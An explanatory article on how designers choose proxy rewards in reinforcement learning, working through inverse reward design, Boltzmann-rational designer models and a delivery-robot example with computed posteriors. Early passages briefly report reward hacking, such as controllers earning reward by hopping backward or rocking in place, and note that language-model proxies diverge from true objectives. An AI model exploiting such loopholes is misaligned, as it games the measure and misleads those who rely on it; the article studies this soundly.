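# Models of how designers choose proxy rewards

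## What is a proxy reward, and why model the person who chose it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent (such as a robot or a game-playing program) learns how to act from numerical rewards. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers to what happens. A proxy reward is the reward function she gives the agent, and it usually captures only part of what she wants. The true reward is the reward function that would express what she wants in every situation, including situations she never thought about. The agent does not know the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes the designer's knowledge of it as implicit, meaning that she can tell good behaviour from bad but has no complete rule to write down.

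Proxy rewards often diverge from the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested hand-scripted controllers on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for human-shaped robots. The controllers earned at least 75% of the reference reward on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping while facing backward or by rocking in place. Language models have the same problem. Their developers build the proxy from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes, and never observe the true objective directly.

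An agent can treat the proxy as the definition of its task. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that the agent instead treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted. To use this evidence, the agent needs some account of how the designer came to choose this proxy over others. A designer model is a rule that gives the probability that a designer with a certain true reward writes a certain proxy. Different designer models lead to different conclusions about what the designer wanted, even when the proxy is the same.

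### A delivery robot

Suppose a designer programs a robot to carry parcels across a garden of square cells. The garden is the robot's environment, which formally consists of a set of states (here, the places where the robot can be), a set of actions (its moves), and a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action. An environment with a reward function and a time limit is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for such problems. The robot's rule for choosing actions in each state is called a policy, and the path that results is called a trajectory.

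To score a trajectory, the designer counts certain aspects of it, its features. She uses three: the length of the route in cells, the number of grass cells on it and the number of lava cells. A dirt path of six cells therefore has the features (6, 0, 0). She then attaches a weight to each feature, and the reward of a route is the weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × length + w₂ × grass cells + w₃ × lava cells

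Negative weights are penalties. Writing a reward function means choosing three numbers. This is a considerable simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who also use weighted sums, list it as a key limitation of their own work.

The robot can meet two situations, and in each it makes a single choice between a short route and a long dirt route with features (6, 0, 0). The short route crosses grass in Situation 1, with features (4, 2, 0), and lava in Situation 2, with features (3, 0, 1). Planning therefore only requires comparing two sums.

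Three weight vectors are available: "length only" (−1, 0, 0), "length and grass" (−1, −2, 0), and "length, grass and lava" (−1, −2, −10). Any of them could be the designer's true reward, and she could write any of them as the proxy. Before seeing the proxy, the robot gives each a one-third probability of being the true reward. The designer wrote "length and grass".

| Weight vector | Situation 1: grass route | Situation 1: dirt route | Selected | Situation 2: lava route | Situation 2: dirt route | Selected |
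|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −4 | −6 | grass | −3 | −6 | lava |
| Length and grass | −8 | −6 | dirt | −3 | −6 | lava |
| Length, grass and lava | −8 | −6 | dirt | −13 | −6 | dirt |

In Situation 1, "length and grass" and "length, grass and lava" give identical scores because the lava weight multiplies zero. A designer who watches her robot there sees it take the dirt route under either vector, so she has no reason to add a penalty for lava. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines a proxy as misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true reward. By that definition, "length and grass" is a well-specified proxy for "length, grass and lava" while the robot stays in Situation 1.

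In Situation 2 the choice of vector matters a good deal. If the designer's true reward is "length, grass and lava", a robot that follows the written proxy gets a true reward of −13, which is 7 less than the −6 it could have had. If she meant exactly what she wrote, perhaps because this robot can cross lava unharmed, a robot that avoids the lava gets −6 when it could have had −3. Distrusting the proxy can therefore lower the true reward too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own cautious robot, which would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava.

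### The proxy as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), it comes down to a single line: the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is its earlier probability multiplied by its predictive power. A hypothesis gains if it made the evidence more likely than one would otherwise have expected. Here the hypotheses are the candidate true rewards and the evidence is the proxy:

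P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We compute the product on the right for each candidate true reward, then scale the products so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior, the candidates' probabilities after the robot has seen the proxy. The last factor is the prior, their probabilities before the robot saw it. The middle factor is the likelihood, which a designer model supplies.

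With equal priors, the relative probability of two designers depends only on how likely each would be to write the proxy reward the robot reads. Suppose a designer who minds lava would write "length and grass" as often as one who doesn't. The two then remain equally probable after the robot reads it. If the designer who minds lava would write it half as often, she becomes half as probable as the other.

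According to the encyclopedia's entry, likelihoods are typically easier to ascertain, and less subjective, than the probabilities people derive from them. A physician can look up how often a test detects a disease. The delivery robot has no comparable record of how often people who dislike lava write rewards that leave it out, so in this case the likelihood is the disputed part of the calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose theirs because it seemed plausible and left studies with human subjects for later.

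Inverse reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, has long inferred reward functions from demonstrations by an expert. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combine a prior over reward functions with a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward, and compute a posterior. They point out that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations one collects. Even a reward written out in numbers has this ambiguity unless the designer had a reason for each one. If she checked only the behaviour the numbers produced, the weight of zero on lava in "length and grass" may be deliberate, or she may never have considered lava.

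Human listeners deal with a similar problem. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually conveys that not all of them are, because she could have said "all" and did not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to this speaker. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extended the idea to many kinds of human feedback. They treat each kind as a choice from a set of options, whether it is a demonstration, a push that corrects a robot's arm, a press of the off switch or a written reward. They translate each option into robot behaviour to evaluate how good it would have been. For a written reward, the options are the rewards the designer could have written.

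### The reward design problem and its inverse

How likely a designer is to write a given proxy depends on the problem she was trying to solve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized that problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, although they were thinking more about evolution than about engineers. Their version has a given learning agent, a set of possible reward functions, a distribution of environments the agent might live in, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

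In one experiment by Singh and his co-authors, a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each time step it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. They searched 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. So a designer who makes no mistake may still write down something other than what she wants, and anyone who took the thirst penalty at face value would wrongly conclude that she values water for its own sake.

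Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took over the problem and changed whose limits matter. For Singh and colleagues, the reward departs from the goal because the agent is a limited learner. In the 2017 version it departs from the goal because the designer is fallible. That version of the reward design problem has four components:

- the true reward;
- an environment, without rewards, in which the designer believes the agent will act;
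- the set of proxy rewards from which she can choose;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory once the agent has a certain proxy in a certain environment.

Her task is to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour scores highest under the true reward. (The notation can mislead a reader who goes from one paper to the other. In 2009 a starred r stands for the best reward to give the agent, in 2017 for the true reward.)

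Inverse reward design starts with the proxy the designer chose and infers the true reward from a set of possible ones. The environment, the set of proxies and the agent model are the same as in the reward design problem. The assumption in both problems is that the designer is skilled enough to favour better proxies. Her probability of choosing a proxy grows exponentially with the score that the behaviour it produces in her environment gets under the true reward.

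For the delivery robot, the possible true rewards are the three vectors, the available proxies are the same three, and the agent model can be that the robot takes the higher-scoring route. The environment is Situation 1, Situation 2 or both, and the proxy doesn't show which. Suppose a designer wants "length, grass and lava" but considers only Situation 1. Her design problem has two equally good solutions, because two of the three proxies send the robot along the dirt route. We therefore can't determine what she wanted from her choice of proxy alone.

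### The literal reading

Even the literal reading, which treats the proxy as identical to the true reward, relies on a model of the designer, and a very confident one. It assumes she writes down her true reward with probability one. Bayes' rule then eliminates every candidate except the written reward, for any prior that gives the written reward some probability.

There is a case for reading the reward literally, as a statement of the designer's goals. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) use the term "confounding" for the practice of equating the agent's goals with the designer's. They observe that researchers seldom question this practice, but they grant that it is a powerful and simple constraint and that giving it up makes the design job harder. They also conjecture that an agent without computational limits would gain nothing from a reward that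 differs from the designer's goals. If that is right, and if the designer can write out what she wants for every situation, the literal reading is correct.

The second condition is the doubtful one. Read literally, the proxy gives the delivery robot no reason to hesitate before it crosses the lava in Situation 2. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a much more capable agent of the same kind, which knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy. They prove a lower bound on how much information the proxy must carry about the true reward for the agent to stay above a safety threshold, and they argue that this amount is impractically large in complex environments. The proof relies on a strong assumption that learning the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other or, in a milder version, of any outcome outside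 the same cluster. Still, the result suggests that the problem with literal reading gets worse as agents get better at optimising.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the designer picks a proxy at random, regardless of what she wants. Every proxy is then equally likely whatever the true reward is, so the robot learns nothing from the one she chose.

### Where designer models differ

Many models are possible between the literal reading and the random designer. They differ in five parts: the designer's objective, the candidates she chose from, the situations she considered, the agent she had in mind, and the search that led to her choice.

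The designer's objective is what she was trying to achieve by writing the reward, together with how reliably she achieves it. In inverse reward design, she wants behaviour that scores well under her true reward. A designer might also have no particular behaviour in mind and write down what she thinks matters. The designer can also be an AI system. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) restates the design problem for a system that writes reward code from a verbal instruction, where the objective is a score for how well the trained behaviour matches the instruction.

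What we can infer from the designer leaving out lava depends on which rewards she considered. Her choice may be evidence about her wishes if she considered "length, grass and lava" and passed it over, but not if she never thought of a lava term. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, note that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of possible proxies, so her real wishes may be more complicated than any reward she could have written. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set of options, and that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference.

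The models also differ in the situations in which the designer tested the reward, or at least imagined it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume one training environment, separate from the one where the robot later acts. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, without regard to the others. Marklund and colleagues have only the environment in which the agent acts, and assume that the proxy is independent of it once the true reward is fixed. Their model has no training environment whose peculiarities could explain an omission.

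The designer's assumptions about the agent matter because she chooses a reward based on what she expects the agent to do with it. The thirst penalty made sense for a slow learner, but the same penalty in a reward for a perfect planner would be better evidence that the designer cares about thirst.

Finally, the models differ in how they assume the designer searched. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the usual procedure as a loop in which the designer proposes a reward, trains a policy, looks at its behaviour, revises the reward, and repeats as needed. Designers rarely compare all the candidates and take the best. The paper abbreviates "iterative reward design" to IRD, the same letters that the 2017 paper uses for inverse reward design. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a designer whose program buys flights. She first penalises only price, and the program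 picks a $6 flight with a stopover when she would have preferred the $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty for stops, gets the flight she wanted, and makes no further changes. She also dislikes overnight flights, but the program had never wrongly picked one, so nothing prompted her to penalise them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the simplest workable option for each of the five parts. The resulting model treats a designer's mistakes as independent of one another. They describe it as one relatively simple error model and call for later models that allow for systematic bias.

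## What does it mean to say that a designer is approximately optimal?

An optimal designer always writes the proxy whose behaviour scores highest under her true reward. An approximately optimal designer usually does so, and when she slips she is more likely to make a cheap mistake than an expensive one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this with a formula that economists and psychologists had long used for other kinds of choice:

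P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × score of the proxy) ÷ the sum of exp(β × score) over all proxies in the candidate set

Researchers call a designer who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, because the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used a formula with the same form to describe the energies of particles.

A proxy's score is the total true reward the agent collects when it is given that proxy and acts in the environment the designer has in mind. If the agent acts partly at random, this total is averaged over its possible trajectories. Because of the exponential function, exp, a proxy that scores one point more than another is e^β times as likely, where e is about 2.72. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the designer favors higher-scoring proxies. At β = 1 an extra point makes a proxy 2.7 times as likely, at β = 0.1 only 1.1 times, and at β = 0 it makes no difference. The sum in the denominator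 covers every proxy she could have written and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The weights the designer wrote enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce in her environment. A grass penalty of −2 and one of −200 both send the delivery robot along the dirt path in Situation 1, so a Boltzmann-rational designer is equally likely to write either.

### Three possible designers in Situation 1

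In Situation 1, "length only" sends the delivery robot along the grass route, with features (4, 2, 0), and the other two proxies send it along the dirt route, with features (6, 0, 0). If β = 1, how likely was the designer to write "length and grass" under each of the three possible true rewards?

Suppose first that she wants "length only". The grass route is then worth −4 to her and the dirt route −6. Writing "length only" scores −4, and writing either of the other proxies scores −6. Her probability of writing "length and grass" is e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁶), or 0.107.

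If she wants "length and grass", the grass route is worth −8 and the dirt route −6. The probability becomes e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁶), or 0.468.

If she wants "length, grass and lava", the scores are still −8 and −6 because neither route has any lava on it, so the probability is still 0.468.

The prior gives each true reward one third, so we only need to divide the three numbers by their sum, 1.043. The posterior is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The same calculation with other values of β gives this table:

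| β | Length only | Length and grass | Length, grass and lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Limit as β grows | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A higher β makes "length only" less probable, because a careful designer who wanted the shortest route would have written a different proxy. But no value of β lets the robot learn from the proxy whether she wants "length and grass" or "length, grass and lava". These two true rewards agree on the value of every route in Situation 1, so any given proxy scores the same under both, and she is equally likely to write it whichever one she wants.

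The tie would remain even if she had written the lava penalty. "Length, grass and lava" also produces the dirt route, so the posterior at β = 1 would still be 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, because they think rewards that lead to similar behaviour in the training environment should count as equally likely, regardless of which one the designer specified. That is odd if she deliberately typed −10 next to "lava". The posterior would differ only if she had written "length only", in which case it would be 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07.

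The tie matters when the robot reaches lava in Situation 2. Crossing the lava saves three points but loses ten if the designer minds lava, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour whenever the probability of "length, grass and lava" is above 0.3. The probability is above 0.3 in every row of the table, but it was already one third before the robot read the proxy. The caution therefore comes from the prior, and the Boltzmann model only keeps the robot from treating the missing lava penalty as proof that lava is harmless.

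### What the denominator does

The dirt route is worth −6 under all three true rewards, so the numerator is always e⁻⁶ and all the evidence in this example comes from the denominator. "Length only" loses probability because a designer who wanted it had a better proxy available.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as calibration. Without the denominator, the inference would favour true rewards that score every trajectory highly. The denominator makes the posterior depend only on differences between the trajectories' scores. If we added ten cells of path before the two routes divide, every score would fall by ten and the posterior would stay the same.

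The denominator also takes the most computation, because each term requires working out what the agent would do under another proxy. This becomes impossible with a large set of candidates, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other, borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning, replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories.

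With the sum over trajectories, β can be read as a number of expert demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave under the proxy in the designer's environment, then updates as if it had seen an expert demonstrate that behaviour β times. At β = 1, the delivery robot updates as if it had seen one demonstration of the dirt route. Its posterior is 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, which differs slightly from the exact answer because it compares two routes instead of three proxies.

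### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues use the same formula for every kind of feedback they consider. They call feedback that fits it a reward-rational choice, and the rule that translates each option into robot behaviour a grounding function. For a written reward, the grounding function is the agent model applied to the training environment. For a press of the off switch, it gives the robot's behaviour up to that moment, followed by standing still.

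A shared formula lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence. If a designer writes a proxy and later corrects the robot's path, the robot multiplies the two likelihoods, each with its own β. Jeon and colleagues worked through an example in which a robot arm must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, starting with 1,371 candidate weight vectors. A proxy with equal weights produced the right movements in two training environments and ruled out many candidates, but some of the remaining ones led to bad movements in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison between two trajectories, every remaining candidate produced the right movement in all four environments.

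In that case study they used a simpler version of the model, obtained by letting β grow without limit. A perfectly rational chooser never picks an option that is worse than another, so her choice constrains the true reward, under which the behaviour she chose must be at least as good as that of every alternative. For the delivery robot, the dirt route must be worth at least as much as the grass route, which rules out "length only" and keeps the other two candidates.

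The constraint version differs slightly from the limit of the Boltzmann formula, because only the formula penalises true rewards under which the designer had many equally good proxies to choose from. Suppose we add a fourth possible true reward with weights (−1, −1, 0), under which both routes in Situation 1 are worth −6. This reward satisfies the constraint, but a designer who holds it is indifferent between all three proxies, so she writes "length and grass" only a third of the time. A designer who prefers the dirt route writes it half the time. In the limit, the posteriors of the four rewards are therefore 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, with the new reward last.

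Jeon and colleagues also apply the idea to the choice between types of feedback. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it reveals something about what she wants through that choice. In their simulation, a robot that took this into account ruled out more reward functions than one that did not, provided people chose the type of feedback with some care. Similarly, a designer's decision to write a reward when she could have given a demonstration may be evidence about what she wants.

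### Why an exponential?

Many rules besides the exponential would make better proxies more likely. The designer's probability of writing a proxy could fall linearly as its score gets worse, or she could choose with equal probability among all proxies that score above a threshold. Researchers have justified the exponential rule in several ways, which differ in how they interpret β.

Jeon and colleagues begin with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. They suppose that the chooser falls short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions meet this condition, and Jeon and colleagues select the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, because any other would assume information that we do not have. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with β determined by ε. β is infinite when ε is zero, and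 it is zero when ε equals the average shortfall from choosing at random. Someone who does worse than random has a negative β and prefers bad options.

We can translate β into the average number of points the delivery robot's designer loses. If she wants "length and grass", her only possible mistake in Situation 1 is to write "length only", which loses her two points. At β = 1 she makes this mistake 6% of the time and loses 0.13 points on average. At β = 0.1 she makes it 29% of the time and loses 0.58 points on average. If she wants "length only", there are two wrong proxies. At β = 1 she picks one of them 21% of the time and loses 0.43 points on average.

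So the same β describes designers of different competence, depending on what they want. If the robot instead assumed an average shortfall of 0.13 for all three designers, the posterior for "length only" would drop from 0.10 to 0.03. The entropy argument does not determine whether to hold β or the shortfall constant.

Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent holds only if satisficing means meeting a threshold on average. A chooser who follows Simon's rule never accepts an option below her threshold and has no reason to favour the best of those above it, whereas a Boltzmann-rational designer sometimes writes the worst proxy and is always most likely to write the best. She also doesn't stop at the first adequate proxy, which would require her to consider proxies in some order.

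An older justification comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed as an axiom in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Under this axiom, a designer who wants "length and grass" would favour it over "length only" by the same odds, 7.4 to 1 at β = 1, whether or not she could also have written "length, grass and lava". Luce showed that anyone who satisfies the axiom chooses as if each option had a value v and a probability proportional to exp(v).

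This support is weaker than it looks, because the axiom does not specify v. Any positive numbers can be written as exponentials. A designer who chose each proxy with probability proportional to the square of some positive score would satisfy Luce's axiom, just as a Boltzmann-rational designer does. We still need a reason to equate v with β times the true reward.

Random utility models assume that a person judges each option with some error, then takes the option that looks best. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed errors. If the errors are independent and follow the double exponential distribution instead, the choices satisfy Luce's axiom, and v is the option's real value divided by the spread of the errors. A high β then means that the designer judges behaviour accurately.

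Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other error distributions give the same probabilities as the double exponential when people choose only between pairs, but not when they also choose among three options. If someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk is instead offered several identical cups of each, her chance of ending up with coffee should not change, and the double exponential is the only distribution that meets this condition. Yellott also reports that normal and double exponential errors give almost identical predictions for pairs, so a modeller who only wants a rough picture of a designer's errors may not need to care which is right.

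The assumption that the errors are independent is harder to accept. "Length and grass" and "length, grass and lava" produce the same dirt route in Situation 1. A designer who misjudges that route would misjudge it under both proxies, but the random utility model gives each proxy its own independent error.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, point out that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason for the double exponential. They derive the formula from the cost of finding things out. Their decision maker does not know what each option is worth. She can investigate, but information has a price, λ per unit, where the amount of information is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions she needs to ask. She decides what to ask, how much to ask and when the remaining uncertainty is not worth removing. The best strategy leads to these choice probabilities:

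P(option) = P₀(option) × exp(value ÷ λ) ÷ the sum of the same product over all options

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ and an extra factor, P₀, the probability that she would choose the option before looking into this case. If all options look alike to her beforehand, P₀ is the same for each and cancels.

This account fits reward design rather well. A designer does not know what behaviour a proxy will produce until she has trained an agent with it, and training takes time and money. She also tends to favour rewards that are simple or that she has used before, and P₀ is a natural place to represent these habits. As information becomes harder to get, she relies more on P₀ and less on how well the proxy works.

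A designer's habits change what we can infer from her proxy. With β still at 1, suppose our designer writes "length and grass" by default, so that P₀ is 0.8 for that proxy and 0.1 for each of the others. When she writes it, the posterior for "length only" is 0.22 instead of 0.10, and the other two true rewards get 0.39 each, because a habitual proxy is weak evidence about what she wants. Now suppose her default is "length only", with P₀ at 0.8, and that P₀ is 0.15 for "length and grass" and 0.05 for "length, grass and lava". If she still writes "length and grass", the posterior for "length only" falls to 0.02, since she has departed from her habit and her choice is stronger evidence.

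These figures assume that all three designers have the same habits. In Matějka and McKay's theory, P₀ follows from what the decision maker expects the options to be worth and how hard it is to get information about them. A designer who dislikes grass would probably start with different expectations from one who doesn't. The robot would have to work out a separate P₀ for each candidate true reward, or learn the habits from records of earlier designs.

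The justification we prefer affects what we expect to change β. If β reflects how accurately the designer judges, a clearer display of the robot's behaviour should raise it. If it reflects how hard it is for her to get information, cheaper training runs should raise it as well. The entropy argument gives us no such prediction, because it describes how little the modeller knows about the designer, not how she works. The inattention account seems the most useful of these for predicting what real designers do, though Matějka and McKay developed it for economic choices and did not test it on anyone who writes rewards.

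### Why β has no meaning without a scale

The formula contains β and the true reward only as a product, so multiplying all of the designer's true weights by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability the same. For example, a designer with the true weights (−1, −2, 0) and β = 1 writes each proxy as often as one with (−10, −20, 0) and β = 0.1.

A robot therefore cannot tell a careless designer who cares a great deal about the outcome from a careful designer who hardly cares. More proxies from the same designer would show how often she makes mistakes, which pins down the product of how careful she is and how much she cares, but not either factor separately. Matějka and McKay find the same equivalence in their model, where multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the price of information by it. In their account, this is expected because people look more closely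 when more is at stake.

Many researchers deal with the problem by fixing the scale. Jeon and colleagues, for example, consider only weight vectors of length one in an experiment on choosing between types of feedback, because the scale of a reward does not affect the best behaviour. This is true for the agent, but the scale does affect how often a Boltzmann-rational designer errs.

The delivery robot is an example. Dividing each of the three true weight vectors by its length leaves "length only" unchanged, divides "length and grass" by 2.2, and divides "length, grass and lava" by 10.2. The lava weight accounts for most of the last vector's length, so the weights on the other two features become very small. A designer with those weights appears to care little about which route the robot takes in Situation 1, so we would expect her to make more mistakes. At β = 1 the posterior becomes 0.12,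 0.47 and 0.40. This breaks the tie and makes the designer who minds lava less probable, although the robot has learned nothing about lava. Normalising rewards can therefore change the posterior as evidence would.

### Setting β too high or too low

Most work on learning rewards from people either fixes β at a convenient value or leaves it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when β is wrong. Their simulated people knew the reward for each of four colours on a grid of 100 squares, and gave a program demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or commands to stop.

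The program first fitted the β that best explained each person's choices in a calibration phase with four known rewards. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback, and the results were about as good as with the person's real β. A default of β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than β = 1 implies, but it did little harm when they were more careful.

In the delivery robot example, assuming too high a β does much more harm than assuming too low a β. Suppose the designer wants "length only" but writes "length and grass" by mistake. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 still gives her true reward a probability of 0.30. At β = 1 the probability is 0.10, and at β = 5 it is about 1 in 22,000. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the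 designer instead wants "length and grass" and writes it, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the probability of her true reward only from 0.45 to 0.35, and no other candidate becomes more probable than it.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain. This is sensible for an agent that has to act, but they measured success mainly by regret, the reward an agent loses by acting on what it inferred. They also found that too low a β made the inferred weights less accurate, so a low β is a greater problem for someone who wants to know what the designer cares about, and not only how to behave.

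The other qualification concerns their proof that underestimating β is safe with an optimal chooser. The proof includes the claim that the designer's true reward is always among the most likely candidates, whatever β we assume. The delivery robot with normalised weights is a counterexample. In Situation 1, a designer who wants "length, grass and lava" cannot do better than to write "length and grass". The robot then assigns a probability of 0.47 to "length and grass" being the true reward, and only 0.40 to "length, grass and lava". The proof fails because a choice can be optimal under the true reward and still be more likely under a different one.

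Their study does not provide a value of β for reward designers, because none of the people in it, real or simulated, wrote a reward. It does suggest that we cannot borrow the value from another task. They also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations by steering at six steps per second under time pressure, and compared trajectories without time pressure. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for the comparisons (p = 0.34), where people chose almost perfectly anyway.

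Calibration would be awkward for reward design. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward to pursue by displaying the points for each colour, but a reward designer who sees the true weights can copy them. An experimenter would have to convey the goal another way, perhaps with examples of good and bad behaviour, and then make sure the designer had understood it.

### Are a designer's mistakes independent?

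The Boltzmann model treats a designer's mistakes as independent, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Each choice is a separate draw from the same distribution, and one mistake is less likely than another only if it loses more true reward.

The assumption that errors are independent matters most when a robot has several proxies from the same designer. Suppose she writes "length and grass" for three robots in three gardens that all look like Situation 1. With β = 1 and independent errors, the posterior for "length only" is 0.10 after the first proxy, 0.03 after the second and 0.006 after the third. But if she copied the grass penalty from an old template each time, the second and third proxies add no information, and the posterior should stay at 0.10.

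Ghosal and colleagues provide some evidence on how far a fitted β can make up for systematic errors. They simulated people who thought too little about the future, paid attention only to the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases. On a scale where zero means no loss and one means doing no better than a random policy, the average regret for people with both of these biases was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with a fitted one, compared with 0.05 for a program that knew the exact biases. Fitting β did not help with optimism, which is a concern for reward design because a designer who underestimates the chance of something going wrong has less reason to write a penalty for it.

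Even a model that closely fits behaviour may not identify the true reward. The Boltzmann formula described the behaviour of extremely shortsighted simulated people well, but about equally well for every candidate reward, so the program could not recover the right one. Similarly, in Situation 1, "length and grass" and "length, grass and lava" explain the delivery robot's proxy equally well.

A natural improvement is to let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single number with a function of the state, so a person can be competent in some states and clumsy in others. A reward designer could then take care over the reward for grass, which she sees every day, but little care over the reward for lava.

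Each state's reward enters the formula multiplied by the β for that state. If β is zero for lava, the lava term vanishes, and a designer who hates lava but pays no attention to it looks the same as one who doesn't mind it. Lerner acknowledges that data from one person cannot distinguish these two designers, and proposes using several people who share a goal but differ in skill. The idea remains largely untested. Lerner recovered the right parameters from simulated agents on a small grid, but did not run the planned experiments with human data.

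We can also model a systematic error directly, without the Boltzmann formula. Suppose designers never add a penalty they do not want and never forget grass, but one in five of those who mind lava forgets to penalise it. A designer who wants "length only" then never writes "length and grass", one who wants "length and grass" always does, and one who wants "length, grass and lava" does so 20% of the time. The posterior probabilities of these three intentions are 0, 0.83 and 0.17. Since 0.17 is below the threshold of 0.3, a robot that maximises expected reward now crosses the lava in Situation 2. It would take the detour only if at least 43% of the designers who mind lava forgot to penalise it.

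## Which candidate rewards did the designer choose from?

A designer's choice of proxy is informative only relative to the alternatives, just as a waiter can't learn whether a guest likes meat from her order at a restaurant that serves only fish. The Boltzmann formula includes the alternatives in its denominator, a normalising sum over the candidate set (the proxy rewards we assume the designer chose from). The robot can read the proxy the designer wrote but usually has no record of the ones she passed over, so the modeller has to guess the candidate set.

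### Several ways to ask for the same route

So far, the delivery robot's designer could write any of three proxies. Suppose instead that her software has settings for route length and grass but not lava. She can then write "length only" or "length and grass". "Length, grass and lava" may still be what she wants, so it remains a possible true reward.

In Situation 1 at β = 1, a designer who wants "length only" now writes "length and grass" with probability e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.119. Under either of the other true rewards, the probability is e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁶), or 0.881. The posterior probability is therefore 0.06 for "length only" and 0.47 for each of the other two, compared with 0.10 and 0.45 with three proxies.

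The robot has the same two routes as before, and the designer can still get either of them, but only one proxy now leads to the dirt route instead of two. This lowers the chance that a designer who wants the short route gets the dirt route by mistake from 21% to 12%, so the dirt route becomes better evidence that she dislikes grass.

The effect gets larger as we add proxies. In Situation 1, any grass penalty stronger than −1 produces the dirt route. Suppose the designer can set the grass weight to zero or to any whole number from −2 down to some limit, again with no lava setting:

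| Strongest grass penalty allowed | Proxies that lead to the dirt route | Posterior for "length only" |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.06 |
| −11 | 10 | 0.23 |
| −101 | 100 | 0.32 |

The range of a slider thus determines how much the robot learns. This can affect what it does. Imagine a new garden where crossing two grass cells saves three cells of walking. A robot that maximises expected reward takes this shortcut if the probability of "length only" is above 0.25, which happens once the candidate set has fifteen or more dirt-route proxies. (Doubling the number of proxies for both routes would change nothing, as with Yellott's identical cups of coffee, tea and milk. The trouble comes from unequal numbers.)

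Whether it is a mistake to count every weight separately depends on how designers go wrong. If a careless designer types a weight more or less at random, and most weights lead to the dirt route, she'll often get the dirt route by accident, so counting every weight is correct. But if she decides which of the two routes she prefers and then enters any weight that produces it, the number of such weights is irrelevant. The second description seems closer to what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind, since their model scores a proxy only by the behaviour it produces.

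### Correcting for duplicates

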